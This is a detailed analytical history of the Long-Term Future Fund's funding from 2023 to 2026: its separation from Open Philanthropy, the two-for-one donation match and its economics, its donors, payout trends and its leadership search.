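Open Philanthropy could also have been responding to the fall in other donations. Linch acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's fixed grants could be fungible with other donors' gifts. If Open Philanthropy gave more when others gave less, its share would have risen even if its opinion of the LTFF had not changed.

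By 3 July 2023, the LTFF still did not have enough money to fund every grant that had passed its bar. It had $992,870 in reserve, about a month's spending, and its managers had put roughly the bottom 40% of those grants on hold.

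## August 2023: the decision to separate

The LTFF was short of money in mid-2023 partly because the field had lost one of its biggest funders, the FTX Future Fund, the previous November. The Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange, had opened in late February 2022. In about four months it made 262 grants and investments worth around $132 million, according to its first public update. In the year to March 2023, the LTFF made almost the same number of grants, worth $9.1 million.

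### What the collapse of FTX changed

Most of the Future Fund's money went to large projects, but 221 of its awards were for less than $500,000 each and totaled about $22 million. They included more than 30 grants to people who were learning new skills or changing careers, the kind of grant the LTFF usually made. More than 100 people outside the Future Fund's staff had budgets to give away, and the staff usually approved their choices within 72 hours. The Future Fund also invested $1 million in Manifold Markets, which the LTFF had supported with $200,000. It could fund applicants whom both the LTFF and Open Philanthropy had turned down, or pay for the next stage of a project that the LTFF had started.

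The Future Fund's staff, including Nick Beckstead, the LTFF's first manager, resigned on 10 November 2022. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022), Beckstead, leopold and colleagues explained that they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about the integrity of the business that funded the grants. In an open letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), the staff warned that the Future Fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already promised, so the people expecting that money had to look for it elsewhere.

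On the same day, Holden Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy was pausing most new longtermist commitments for about a month, with exceptions for urgent requests. Karnofsky (2022), in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, explained that it was raising its funding bar mainly because more projects would now be asking it for money and its own capital had shrunk, partly due to a fall in shares of Meta, Facebook's parent company. To set the new bar, staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants that Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, reported that about 55% of Open Philanthropy's own spending over those months would have met the new bar. He still expected its longtermist spending to stay level or rise. Open Philanthropy was therefore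 about to reject projects it would once have funded, while becoming more dominant in the field.

In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal wrote that the collapse brought the LTFF more applications and made each decision harder, because applicants had fewer alternatives. The LTFF also lost a manager, Rebecca Kagan, who sat on the board of Effective Ventures and whose work there after the collapse left her no time for the fund.

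Donations also fell. In late August, Linch and calebp (2023) wrote in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* that much of the decline was probably due to FTX, since the crash had also left other longtermist organisations with funding gaps. Those organisations were presumably asking many of the same donors. Parikh admitted that he had spent relatively little time on donors.

A commenter on the forum post *Alignment grantmaking is funding-limited right now* doubted that the LTFF was short of money, because its public figures showed $2 million in the bank. At the fund's target rate of spending, that would have lasted only two months. The shortage was already affecting applicants. In the comments on the April 2023 payout report by Bergal and colleagues, one reader described an applicant who had never heard that the fund was putting grants on hold. Another person had applied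 in late April and emailed twice over four months without getting an answer, and the fund apologised.

In *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, Skoglund and Jona (2023) counted five new grantmakers that started in 2023, four of which focused on AI or the long-term future. But two of these had fairly small amounts of money to give and many applicants: Lightspeed Grants received about 600 applications and the Nonlinear Network about 500. The number of funders recovered faster than total funding, and Open Philanthropy remained by far the largest funder.

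### Open Philanthropy's proposal

Parikh announced the separation on 2 August 2023. Posting as calebp, he wrote that since the Future Fund closed, he and Open Philanthropy had both grown keener on a grantmaker that was "legibly independent" of Open Philanthropy, meaning that outsiders could see its independence. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the LTFF's largest funder, had approached him earlier that year with proposed steps and then worked closely with him on the plan.

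Claire Zabel, who wrote a section of the announcement on Open Philanthropy's behalf, wanted the LTFF and the EAIF to depend less on Open Philanthropy's opinion of them, and to have time to find other supporters while they kept funding strong applicants. Open Philanthropy would match other people's donations for six months, so that how much it gave would depend on the judgment of donors who had assessed the funds for themselves. She warned readers not to take the match as a strong endorsement. Open Philanthropy was offering it because, in its past experience, the funds had reasonable processes and had often supported valuable projects that it had not come across itself.

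Zabel described a compromise between two goals. Open Philanthropy wanted other grantmakers to exist in case it had blind spots, but it also wanted to save its money for the projects it thought best. The commenter MichaelStJules gave more weight to the second goal. Replying to Linch and calebp, he compared the match to the large final grant Open Philanthropy made when it spun off its work on criminal justice reform. He argued that Open Philanthropy had raised its bar and might have concluded that the two funds no longer met it. He added that it might also prefer to choose grants itself, and that the departing chairs would have more time to help.

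Parikh had already pointed to some evidence against this. Open Philanthropy had given the funds large grants in the past and was now offering to match donations, which suggested that it did not have much better uses for the money. It would give each fund up to $3.5 million in six months, compared with about $3 million to the LTFF in all of 2022, or 40% of the $7.4 million in donations that Linch and calebp reported. Zabel wrote that this money would otherwise probably have gone to other longtermist grants. Open Philanthropy seems to have wanted the LTFF to survive, but not to have to vouch for it or support it indefinitely.

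### What the separation was meant to achieve

Parikh listed several possible benefits of the separation, beginning with more varied perspectives among funders. Both chairs worked on Zabel's team at Open Philanthropy, so a mistaken view on that team could easily have affected both funds. Linch Zhang and Parikh did not expect the LTFF's outlook to change much, but they thought the fund would be a bit less likely to repeat Open Philanthropy's errors.

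Parikh also wanted small and medium-sized projects to rely less on a single funder. A researcher with no grant from Open Philanthropy could apply to the LTFF, but both sources of funding would shrink if Open Philanthropy lost interest in that kind of work and also cut its support for the LTFF. The LTFF needed other donors to solve this problem, since new managers would not reduce its reliance on Open Philanthropy's money.

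Another aim was to make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy, which Parikh thought would be good for Open Philanthropy too. A researcher who knew that the LTFF's chair, Bergal, worked for Open Philanthropy might avoid criticising it in public for fear of losing two possible funders at once. Bergal might never have held such criticism against anyone, but the researcher could not be sure of that, so outsiders needed to be able to see that the fund was independent.

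The LTFF's own managers felt some of this pressure. Parikh reported several conversations with fund managers who thought they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight in their decisions. Open Philanthropy had not asked for this deference, and neither Parikh nor the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who evaluated EA Funds thought it necessary. Parikh hoped the managers would come to feel less beholden. These conversations are better evidence of Open Philanthropy's influence than its share of the budget, because they concern how managers thought about grants, but they do not show how many decisions changed as a result.

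Parikh wanted EA Funds to be free to pursue work that it considered highly promising but Open Philanthropy considered less so. Open Philanthropy's grants had come with few restrictions, so the fund could already do some of this. But a fund that expects to ask for another grant has a reason not to spend the current one on work its funder considers a poor use of money.

The last aim was to protect each organisation from the other's mistakes. Linch and calebp added that Open Philanthropy wanted fewer entanglements partly to reduce risks to its reputation. They also warned donors that EA Funds had much less control over its grantees than the head of a medium-sized organisation has over staff, and might be unable to stop a grantee from damaging effective altruism's reputation. While an Open Philanthropy employee chaired the LTFF, such a grant could also embarrass Open Philanthropy. Donors who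 distrusted Open Philanthropy could also hold the connection against the fund.

### The new arrangements

Max Daniel stepped down as the EAIF's chair on the day of the announcement, and Bergal planned to step down as the LTFF's chair in October. Parikh wrote that EA Funds was unlikely to let an Open Philanthropy employee chair a fund again, though he added in a footnote that this was not a strong commitment.

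Parikh would also stop meeting regularly with Zabel and would instead meet with another member of the Effective Ventures board who did not work at Open Philanthropy. The announced changes did not include Zabel leaving the board. Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grants with the match, so the amount it gave would depend on how much the LTFF raised from others.

The rule about chairs did not apply to other fund managers. One commenter on calebp's announcement welcomed the end of all overlap in staff, but Daniel Eth, a guest manager at the LTFF, corrected him, saying that Open Philanthropy employees could still be ordinary fund managers. Eth presumed that they would be a minority. They would have less power than the chair, who checked most decisions, but could have considerable influence over the applications they assessed.

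The two organisations also remained financially connected. Open Philanthropy would provide two of every three dollars raised under the match, a larger share than the 40% it had supplied in 2022. EA Funds also planned to start seeking out information security projects rather than waiting for applications, and expected Open Philanthropy to pay for this at first. Parikh said he did not yet know who would cover running costs. He might raise the money separately, charge the funds, or approach a few private donors.

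An applicant, Brian Wang, asked whether the separation would help people who already had money from Open Philanthropy. Wang believed that the LTFF and the EAIF excluded them by default. The announcement did not cover this, although such a rule would have made it harder for Open Philanthropy's grantees to get a second opinion.

### The costs Parikh expected

Parikh thought EA Funds should spend a much larger share of its time raising money, and he expected that it would. He estimated that it had been putting about 100 times as much effort into evaluating and comparing grants as into fundraising. He was its only full-time employee, so he would have to either do the extra fundraising himself or pay someone else to do it.

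Parikh also expected to reject good projects. He thought that unless donations rose, the LTFF would receive only about $360,000 a month even with the match, compared with the $1 million it could usefully spend. Some of the rejected applications would meet other funders' standards, and he hoped to refer them elsewhere. Robert Van Buskirk, a volunteer organiser, suggested offering such applicants a third of what they had requested and letting them redesign their projects. The fund already adjusted budgets, but Parikh worried that applicants might feel unable to refuse a bad offer from someone with so much power over them.

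Finding new chairs and managers would be difficult too. Parikh said that few people had grantmaking experience, EA Funds had too little capacity to manage new recruits, good candidates had other valuable work, and some feared that a connection with effective altruism would limit their careers. Joel Becker, who gave out grants for Manifund, was puzzled, because Manifund and the Future Fund had found part-time grantmakers quite easily. Bergal replied under *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that those jobs were different, because people at Manifund could choose the grants that excited them and make them in their own time, while an LTFF manager had to work through whatever came in. Adam Gleave, for example, had left the LTFF and later given out grants for Manifund.

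Bergal was not convinced that people doing good research should take on this extra work, and admitted that her doubts had made her a less persuasive recruiter. But lowering the standard made more work for her, because she had to reread applications when she could not trust a weaker manager's summary. The LTFF later advertised for a full-time chair, who would therefore have no second job at Open Philanthropy. The advertisement described the fund as one of the few significant alternatives to Open Philanthropy, offering "(some) worldview diversification".

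### Praise and suspicion

Much of the public response was friendly. Nathan Young, a forum user, was unsure whether the plan would work but liked the attempt to make the field "less unipolar" and thanked EA Funds for taking a big risk. An AI safety worker posting as porby found the new figures alarming. Porby was considering earning money to donate and saw a real chance that one person's earnings would far exceed the funds' current budget, which suggested to porby that coordination in the field had gone wrong.

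JJ Hepburn had mixed feelings. He wrote that his experience with EA Funds was a significant part of his decision to close his organisation, AI Safety Support. He did not say publicly what had happened. Parikh apologised and contacted him privately.

The harshest criticism came from a long-time donor in the comments on the EA Funds announcement. The donor thought of the LTFF and the EAIF as a "slush fund" that Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures used to give money to their friends, and hoped the separation would change that impression. The donor later acknowledged that the impression might be out of date, or might really be about the EAIF and so unfair to the LTFF.

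In reply, the fund's side pointed to the LTFF's recent payout report and argued that relatively few of its grants depended on accepting longtermist philosophy. The donor appreciated the report but, having some experience with airborne disease, was struck by how little expertise effective altruism had in that area, and thought that its funders preferred people who shared their values to the leading experts. The donor also said that EA Funds had no real system for preventing conflicts of interest. The fund's side asked for examples of pandemic grants that the fund should have refused or made. The donor offered to discuss them privately but did not want to argue about particular LTFF grants in public.

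The accusation came without examples, so readers could not check it against the LTFF, but some of it matched what Kagan had seen inside the fund. In a comment on Bergal's post the next day, she wrote that managers relied heavily on their personal networks and other people's impressions, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. She added that managers were also more likely to rely on Open Philanthropy's assessment when considering new organisations with large budgets. She had not returned to the fund because she had doubts about moving money mostly within existing social circles with little supervision.

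Kagan thought the managers had too little time to assess strangers properly, but she did not accuse them of deliberately rewarding friends. She welcomed the separation from Open Philanthropy but also wanted full-time staff, more support for them and recruitment from a wider pool. Replacing the chair would not by itself give part-time managers more time to investigate unfamiliar applicants, and the LTFF now had to raise money for that time as well as for grants.

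## August 2023 to January 2024: the two-for-one donation match

Open Philanthropy promised the LTFF and the EAIF $2 for every $1 that other donors gave them in the six months from 2 August 2023. It would pay each fund at most $3.5 million, so a fund that raised $1.75 million from independent donors would receive the full match and have $5.25 million in total. The funds had to keep operating broadly as before. Open Philanthropy did not commit to anything after January 2024, and Parikh warned that any later match might well be at a lower rate.

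Open Philanthropy would not match gifts from anyone who gave more than $5 million a year to the two funds combined, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to effective altruism, longtermism and the reduction of catastrophic risks as a whole, though the funds could still accept these gifts. Claire Zabel explained that matching them might make the funds more dependent on the field's existing major donors, when Open Philanthropy wanted them to be less dependent. The rule did not guarantee a broad base of supporters, since a single new donor could have used up the match for both funds by giving $3.5 million.

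### A gap of $4.1 million

In the joint appeal, Linch Zhang set the LTFF's six-month target at $6.2 million, made up of $1 million a month for grants and $200,000 towards running costs. Based on past trends, Parikh expected individuals to give about $700,000 without any special effort. The match would turn this into $2.1 million, leaving the LTFF $4.1 million short.

Donors could close the gap by giving about $2 million more. The first $1.05 million would use up the rest of the match and bring in $2.1 million from Open Philanthropy, for a total of $3.15 million. The remaining $950,000 or so would be unmatched. In total, the plan called for $2.7 million from independent donors and $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy.

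Parikh had been more hopeful in the announcement of 2 August. He thought another $1.27 million from the public would be enough, but he had not allowed for the limit on the match. Matching that sum and the donations he already expected would have required about $4 million from Open Philanthropy, $500,000 more than it had offered.

The managers disagreed about how much money the fund could use well. Oliver Habryka thought the next $1.3 million, or about $430,000 before matching, would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker. Many people who had just finished the SERI MATS programme were asking for money to continue their research, and they could not wait long. But Habryka was unsure about the value of anything beyond about $2 million, and his reservations about the LTFF had kept him from raising money for it in public. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, had just read a batch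 of AI safety applications and wanted to fund between a third and a half of them. He thought the fund could use an extra $2 million to $3 million.

Parikh guessed that $100 given immediately was as useful to the fund as $140 given three months later, or about $350 given after the match had ended. Most of the second figure comes from the match, which could turn $100 into $300. One commenter doubted the first figure, pointing out that many of the grants awaiting funding were salaries for six to twelve months, and asked why the fund could not pay half now and the rest once larger donors came forward. The fund replied that researchers on three-month grants would spend much of their time looking for other jobs, and that some would leave for universities or companies. Zhang was not sure that Parikh's numbers were right, but stressed that the managers could not plan around gifts that donors were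 only considering.

In the LTFF's listing on Manifund, Zhang also wrote that the fund would probably shrink if too few donors were excited about it, and that it would be hard to recruit a full-time chair for a fund with little to give away.

### What a matched dollar achieved

Under the old fixed grants, Open Philanthropy could respond to an extra dollar from a donor by giving a dollar less. With the match, it instead gave more when other donors did.

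Zabel had said that the matching money would otherwise probably go to Open Philanthropy's other longtermist grants, so a donor had to consider what those grants would have achieved. Let L be the good that a dollar does at the LTFF, and O the good that it does in Open Philanthropy's next-best use. A $1 gift puts $3 into the LTFF, which does 3L of good, and takes $2 from Open Philanthropy's other grants, which would have done 2O. The net effect is 3L − 2O.

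If Open Philanthropy would have wasted the money, O is zero and the gift is worth 3L, as a simple reading of "two-for-one" suggests. If a dollar does as much good at Open Philanthropy as at the LTFF, the gift is worth L, the same as an unmatched donation. If a dollar does one and a half times as much good at Open Philanthropy, the gift does no net good, and above that ratio it does net harm. The table applies the formula to a $1,000 gift, with results in dollars' worth of LTFF grants.

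| Value of a dollar at Open Philanthropy, if a dollar at the LTFF is worth 1 | Net effect of a $1,000 gift |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | $3,000 |
| 0.5 | $2,000 |
| 0.9 | $1,200 |
| 1 | $1,000 |
| 1.25 | $500 |
| 1.5 | $0 |

The formula can also be written as L + 2(L − O), the value of the donor's own dollar plus twice the difference in value between a dollar at the LTFF and one at Open Philanthropy. Compared with no match, the offer therefore gave donors more reason to give if they thought the LTFF made better use of money than Open Philanthropy, and less if they thought the reverse. This suited Open Philanthropy's aim of making its support depend on people who had judged the LTFF for themselves, as long as donors understood the offer.

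On Manifund, Anton Makiievskyi wrote that he would keep donating while the match lasted because it was too good a deal to miss. Zhang replied that he was fairly confident Open Philanthropy would not have given the LTFF this money without the public's donations. But he warned that a matched donation might do much less than three times the good of an ordinary one, because the matching money came out of Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget and not, for instance, Dustin Moskovitz's personal spending. Donors should therefore be less excited by the match the more they admired Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants, in Zhang's view.

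This was an unusual warning for a fundraiser to volunteer. It also exposed an awkward feature of the appeal, which described the LTFF's grants as about as good as Open Philanthropy's in AI safety and community building. A donor who accepted that comparison, and thought it also held for whatever Open Philanthropy would fund next, would set O equal to L and get no advantage from the match. The match offered an advantage only to donors who thought the LTFF was better or who placed extra value on having a second funder.

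Parikh had taken Open Philanthropy's offer as a sign that it did not have much better uses for the money. By the same arithmetic, if Open Philanthropy believed that donors would otherwise have spent their dollars on nothing useful, it would have gained from the match, by its own estimates, as long as O was less than 1.5L. It could therefore have made the offer even if it thought that LTFF grants did almost a third less good per dollar than its own. If it thought donors' other choices had some value, it would have needed a higher opinion of the LTFF to gain from the match, though it may also have accepted a loss to have an independent funder in the field.

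Open Philanthropy limited its match to $3.5 million. If other people were going to give $1.75 million anyway, it would pay the full amount with or without an individual donor's gift. The gift would then bring in no extra matching money and would be worth L, whatever the donor thought of Open Philanthropy. The LTFF was aiming for about $950,000 beyond the limit, so a donor who expected the fund to reach its target should have ignored the match, except that an early gift might bring the matching money in sooner.

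### What donors gave

By 13 September, the appeal had raised about $1.1 million for the LTFF, according to Linch Zhang, who counted only money in the bank and very reliable promises. At the rate Parikh had expected, the public would have taken more than nine months to give that much. The match brought the total to $3.3 million, or about $550,000 a month for the six months. Zhang wrote that the fund was no longer "very funding constrained", though it could still have used another $450,000 a month.

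The fund needed another $650,000 from donors to claim the whole match, and had raised it by 21 December, about six weeks before the deadline. Giving had slowed by then. Donors had given the first $1.1 million within six weeks, but may have taken as long as fourteen weeks to give the rest, a rate of around $200,000 a month. This was still more than the $120,000 a month Parikh had expected from past trends. Without the match, though, $200,000 a month would have paid for only a fifth of the grants the managers wanted to make.

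The money helped applicants before the match ended. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues wrote in the next payout report that the LTFF's funding bar had peaked around September 2023 and then fallen, and they thanked the new donors for the change. By spring 2024, the bar was back to roughly its early 2023 level.

The EAIF did much worse. It had raised about $500,000 by 13 September, and by 21 December it had claimed only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million in matching funds. Zhang did not expect it to claim the rest and suggested that donors who liked both funds equally should now choose the EAIF if they thought it would use money better than Open Philanthropy. The EAIF later reported about $1 million in matched donations, so it must have received about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and left $1.5 million unclaimed. When the fixed grants stopped, it had fewer other supporters to turn to than the LTFF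 did.

In December 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to EA Funds totaling $5,026,513. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures both described the grants as support for operating expenses and for regranting by the LTFF and the EAIF, without saying how much was for each purpose. Neither mentioned the match, but the grants were probably the matching payment rather than a return to fixed support. The LTFF's $3.5 million and the $1.3 million that the EAIF had claimed by 21 December add up to $4.8 million, which would leave about $227,000 for operating expenses. However, Open Philanthropy could have divided the money differently.

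### Who the donors were

The LTFF did not publish a list of the people who gave the $1.75 million, and the donors who can be identified account for only part of it.

One of them was Evan Hubinger, a regrantor on Manifund, which meant that someone else had given him a budget to distribute as he saw fit. He wrote that the LTFF's grants had consistently impressed him and that it seemed to be in unusual need of money, so he would give it most of what remained in his budget. His main reservation was that this "sort of defeats the purpose of regranting". A donor who had chosen Hubinger to find projects would now be relying on the LTFF's managers to find them.

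That donor was anonymous. According to Manifund's review of 2023, a person it called "D" had provided about $1.5 million for five regrantors, including Hubinger, with budgets of up to about $400,000 each. Hubinger gave $100,000 to another project that year and made several other grants, so his gift to the LTFF was probably well below $400,000. His support was independent of Open Philanthropy, but he was not an outsider, since he disclosed that he had once been an LTFF manager.

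Zhang worried about conflicts of interest in the other direction too. The LTFF had given an early grant to Manifold Markets, Manifund's parent organisation, so Zhang asked Manifund to avoid promoting the fund. Zhang also asked regrantors not to give to the LTFF if it had paid them in the past year or they expected to apply to it in the next. The field was so small that the people best placed to judge the fund were often its grantees, applicants or former staff.

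About 40 other people on Manifund gave their own money, donating a total of $95,000 to all the projects in the site's open call, so their gifts to the LTFF could have made up only a few per cent of the $1.75 million. Adrian Kelly gave partly because the fund had supported Manifold. Marcus Abramovitch, a regrantor, thought that was one of the fund's worst grants, since Manifold was a private company with investors. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, replied that it had no investors at the time, had not yet incorporated, and had received only $22,000 in other grants.

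Jaan Tallinn, a large donor to the LTFF in 2021, gave again. In its announcement for the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed $564,000 from him to the LTFF through its own process and $197,659 through Lightspeed Grants, a new grantmaker that year, for a total of $761,659. The two ran their rounds at the same time, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund took Lightspeed's decisions into account to avoid accidentally overfunding applicants to both.

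Open Philanthropy probably did not match Tallinn's $761,659. The whole round came to $21.29 million, according to the announcement, and roughly $1.5 million of that was from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Nearly all of the rest was from Tallinn, so he gave close to $20 million in half a year, and his giving for the full year was very likely above the limit for matched donors. If his donation was not matched, it came on top of the $5.25 million and brought the LTFF to about $6 million, almost exactly what it had asked for. If it was matched, Tallinn alone provided more than two-fifths of the donations that the LTFF needed for the full match.

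The LTFF also won the support of Giving What We Can, which ran its donation platform. In November 2023, Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) named the LTFF as a top-rated fund. The research team aimed to check the work of the grantmakers and charity evaluators that donors rely on, which it said no independent organisation had done before. Giving What We Can split the budget of a new pool, the Risks and Resilience Fund, equally between the LTFF and the Longtermism Fund, which is run by Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to donors.

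Giving What We Can found that the LTFF had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money. It was less satisfied with the speed of the fund's decisions and with its written reasons for making grants, which it thought were too few, too uniform and not good enough. It attributed most of these problems to a lack of staff time as applications increased. It found no clear reason to prefer either the LTFF or Longview's fund over the other.

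Giving What We Can's evaluation was the sort of outside judgment that Zabel had hoped would replace Open Philanthropy's. But it covered the LTFF and not Open Philanthropy, so donors could use it to help estimate L but not O, and they needed both to judge whether the match was a good deal.

The recommendation also brought in little money at first. According to Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund*, the pool collected $111,248 and £15,807 in the last quarter of 2023. The LTFF's half, worth about $66,000, arrived early in 2024, after the LTFF had claimed the whole match. Some donors may have read the recommendation and given to the LTFF directly, which would make its effect larger than the pool's accounts show. Giving What We Can kept recommending the LTFF until it closed.

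### A larger share from Open Philanthropy

During the match, the LTFF depended on Open Philanthropy for a larger share of its money than before the separation. Open Philanthropy supplied $3.5 million of every $5.25 million in matched funds, or two-thirds, compared with 40% in 2022. Including Tallinn's grants as unmatched money lowers the share to 58%. Even if the LTFF had met its target by raising exactly $2.7 million from independent donors, Open Philanthropy would have supplied 56%.

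Open Philanthropy's share rose because it was giving faster, while support from independent donors roughly held steady. Independent donors provided the $1.75 million in less than five months, or about $380,000 a month. In 2022 they had given between $4 million and $6 million, or $330,000 to $500,000 a month. Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million was probably about as much as it had contributed to the LTFF's grants in all of 2022.

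At the EAIF, by contrast, Open Philanthropy's share of funding fell from 84% to about 63%. The fund received about $1.2 million from individuals and $2 million from Open Philanthropy over roughly the same months. It had done worse than the LTFF at finding donors, and it looked more independent than before only because it had failed to claim $1.5 million in matching funds.

Open Philanthropy's share of the LTFF's income is a poor measure of what the match changed. The LTFF could not count on any of Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million until other people had given. It no longer risked a cut to its next fixed grant from Open Philanthropy, because there was no next fixed grant, but it had to replace two-thirds of its matched income once the matching money ran out.

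Running costs were an exception. Zhang had proposed that LTFF donors pay their share of these costs, so that about 94% to 97% of each donation would go to grantees instead of 100%. But the December grants included money for operating expenses, and Open Philanthropy recommended another $602,000 for them in January 2025, a year after the match ended.

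## 2024 to mid-2026: running on independent donors

When the match ended in January 2024, Open Philanthropy had promised the LTFF no more money for grants. The fund was already paying out less by then. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) reported in *May 2023 to March 2024* that it had paid $5.36 million to 141 grantees in those eleven months, compared with $12.16 million to 327 grantees in the previous sixteen. The table adjusts for the different lengths of the two periods.

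| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Paid out per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Grants per month | 20 | 13 |
| Average grant | $37,200 | $38,000 |
| Share of all applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Share accepted, leaving out those rejected at first sight | 50.0% | 23.7% |

Monthly spending fell by 36% and the number of grants by 37%, while the average grant hardly changed. The managers saved money by refusing more applicants. Demand held up, with the fund deciding on about 75 applications a month in the second period, roughly as many as it had received each month in the first. The chance of a grant for an applicant whose proposal got a full reading fell from one in two to less than one in four.

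The separation from Open Philanthropy explains little of this fall. The match was worth about a year of Open Philanthropy's earlier support, and the managers had started putting approved grants on hold before they announced the separation. By then the fund had lost a large part of the public's donations and, probably, the savings it had drawn on in 2022. Some of the new money also came too late to offset the fall. Open Philanthropy recommended its December grants in the eighth month of the period, and at the end of March the fund still had about $930,000 of recommended grants to pay.

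Some of the remaining grants were tiny. Joshua Clymer received $1,500 to rent computer chips to test whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones (they did not do so reliably). Others barely passed, such as $99,330 for Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintains websites for people entering AI safety. Two of the managers who closely examined the proposal doubted that it met the bar. It passed a vote because the principal investigator strongly supported it, and the fund tended to back a project when one manager was very keen and the others were neutral.

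### How donations moved the funding bar

The managers raised the bar for funding at the end of 2022 because the whole field had less money, and again in 2023 because the LTFF was running out of cash. The bar came back down after the match, so an application scoring 2.7 that failed at the September peak would have passed the following spring. Linch Zhang had published a list of hypothetical grants that the fund would narrowly reject, and in the payout report he told donors to read it as a list of grants the fund would now narrowly accept.

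Bergal and colleagues had predicted in 2023 that the bar would vary more and depend more on individual donations. For example, suppose a fund gets $3 million a year from independent donors and a fixed $2 million from Open Philanthropy. If the independent donors give a third less, the budget falls by a fifth, from $5 million to $4 million. Without the fixed grant, the same drop in donations would cut the budget by a third, so the fund would have to raise its bar further. It could also lower the bar further when donations recovered.

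By Zhang and Parikh's 2023 estimates, an extra $500,000 over six months would lower the bar by about a tenth of a point, so one wealthy donor could change the outcome for every applicant whose score fell within that tenth. But they had probably overestimated how much money a given bar required. The bar was back near 2.5 by spring 2024, after the fund had paid out an average of less than $500,000 a month, while they had estimated that a bar at that level would require more than $800,000 a month. Either the fund was getting fewer high-scoring applications than they had expected, or by spring it was spending the matching money much faster than the average suggests.

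### Giving and spending after March 2024

In an update on Manifund around the end of 2024, Zhang wrote that the LTFF had spent both the donations it received there and Open Philanthropy's matching money. He regretted that its latest payout report still ended in March 2024. Spending since then has to be estimated from the lifetime total reported by EA Funds, which is just under $35 million. Subtracting the roughly $26 million paid out up to March 2024 leaves about $9 million for the 28 months to the end of July 2026.

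That is about $320,000 a month, well under half the rate of 2022 and early 2023. The figure may be somewhat low, because the $35 million may leave out grants that recipients asked the fund not to publish. Even so, the fund was spending just under $4 million a year, less than its managers had planned. In their 2023 advertisement for a chair, they aimed for $5 million to $15 million a year.

According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund had about $3.7 million left in August 2026. Adding this to the $9 million gives $12.7 million, part of which was already in the account in March 2024. If that part was between $1 million and $3 million, donors gave the fund $350,000 to $420,000 a month over the following 28 months.

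This rough estimate is close to the $380,000 a month that independent donors gave during the match, and within the 2022 range of $330,000 to $500,000. Independent support seems to have stayed about level for four years. These donors kept giving after the separation, but the fund did not attract enough new ones to replace Open Philanthropy.

Few of the independent donors can be identified. Users of Manifold Markets gave $25,437 through the site's charity programme in the first half of 2024, less than a tenth of what the LTFF spent in a month. Most of the money must have come from larger donors, or from many smaller ones, whose names EA Funds did not publish.

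Open Philanthropy does not appear to have funded any more LTFF grants. In April 2025, calebp and colleagues said it did not fund EA Funds' grantmaking and they did not expect this to change in the foreseeable future. It now supported only running costs.

### The search for a chair

After Asya Bergal's departure, the LTFF had neither a chair nor its largest donor. Zhang had warned in the Manifund listing that the fund would be "relatively directionless" if it found no good replacement chair. The job advertisement offered a competitive salary and a three-month trial. The new chair would make final decisions on grants and help raise money. Applications closed on 23 October 2023. On 21 November, the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) reported that its managers had assessed a first batch and would probably still skim late applications, though they did not promise to.

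By the spring 2024 payout report, the fund's managers had stopped considering new candidates to lead it, and Zhang called the advertisement "mostly a historical curiosity". Caleb Parikh, who already ran EA Funds, was interim chair of the LTFF. The fund had gained a full-time employee in Zhang, who joined EA Funds to work mainly on the LTFF, but it did not get the new leader its managers had advertised for. EA Funds later listed the position among its "resolved or inactive" searches.

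The chair no longer worked for Open Philanthropy, so the search had achieved part of its purpose. But Parikh now had to check the LTFF's decisions as well as raise money for all of EA Funds, and he had found little time for fundraising even before this.

### A second fund for other donors

In December 2023, members of the LTFF's team launched the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, or ARM Fund, to reach donors outside effective altruism. These donors might worry about AI but not accept longtermism, or not want to fund the LTFF's work on biology and other risks. According to the ARM Fund's *Grants* page, the new fund would work much like the LTFF but consider only catastrophic risks from AI. It hoped to make its first grants early in 2024.

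As a track record, it listed twelve grants its team had already recommended through the LTFF. They ranged from $2,500 for part-time work on a research paper to $300,000 for the second round of SERI MATS, and totaled about $1.35 million. The average was $112,000, about three times the LTFF's usual grant, so the list gave newcomers a flattering impression of how large and established the projects were.

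The ARM Fund could reduce dependence on one donor only if it found people who would not have given to the LTFF. If existing donors moved their gifts to it, the LTFF would have less money. The same grantmakers would choose its grants, so it did not add a separate judgment. The ARM Fund was still making grants when the LTFF closed, and some of the LTFF's managers planned to continue their grantmaking there. It is unclear how much it raised from outsiders.

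Zhang also hoped for institutions and larger individual donors, who would steady the LTFF's income and let it plan further ahead. But with grants at $320,000 a month, a single institution giving $2 million a year would have paid for about half of them, a larger share than Open Philanthropy had provided in 2022. The fund needed several such donors to be both stable and independent, and it had trouble finding any.

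### What Good Ventures stopped funding

The need for other donors became more pressing across the field in June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" and, by default, would not enter new causes in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and it was not closing any whole programme. Good Ventures said that it had expanded too quickly and that every new area took up its leaders' time and energy. It hoped that other donors would take on some of the work. Good Ventures, not the Open Philanthropy staff who recommended its grants, made the decision.

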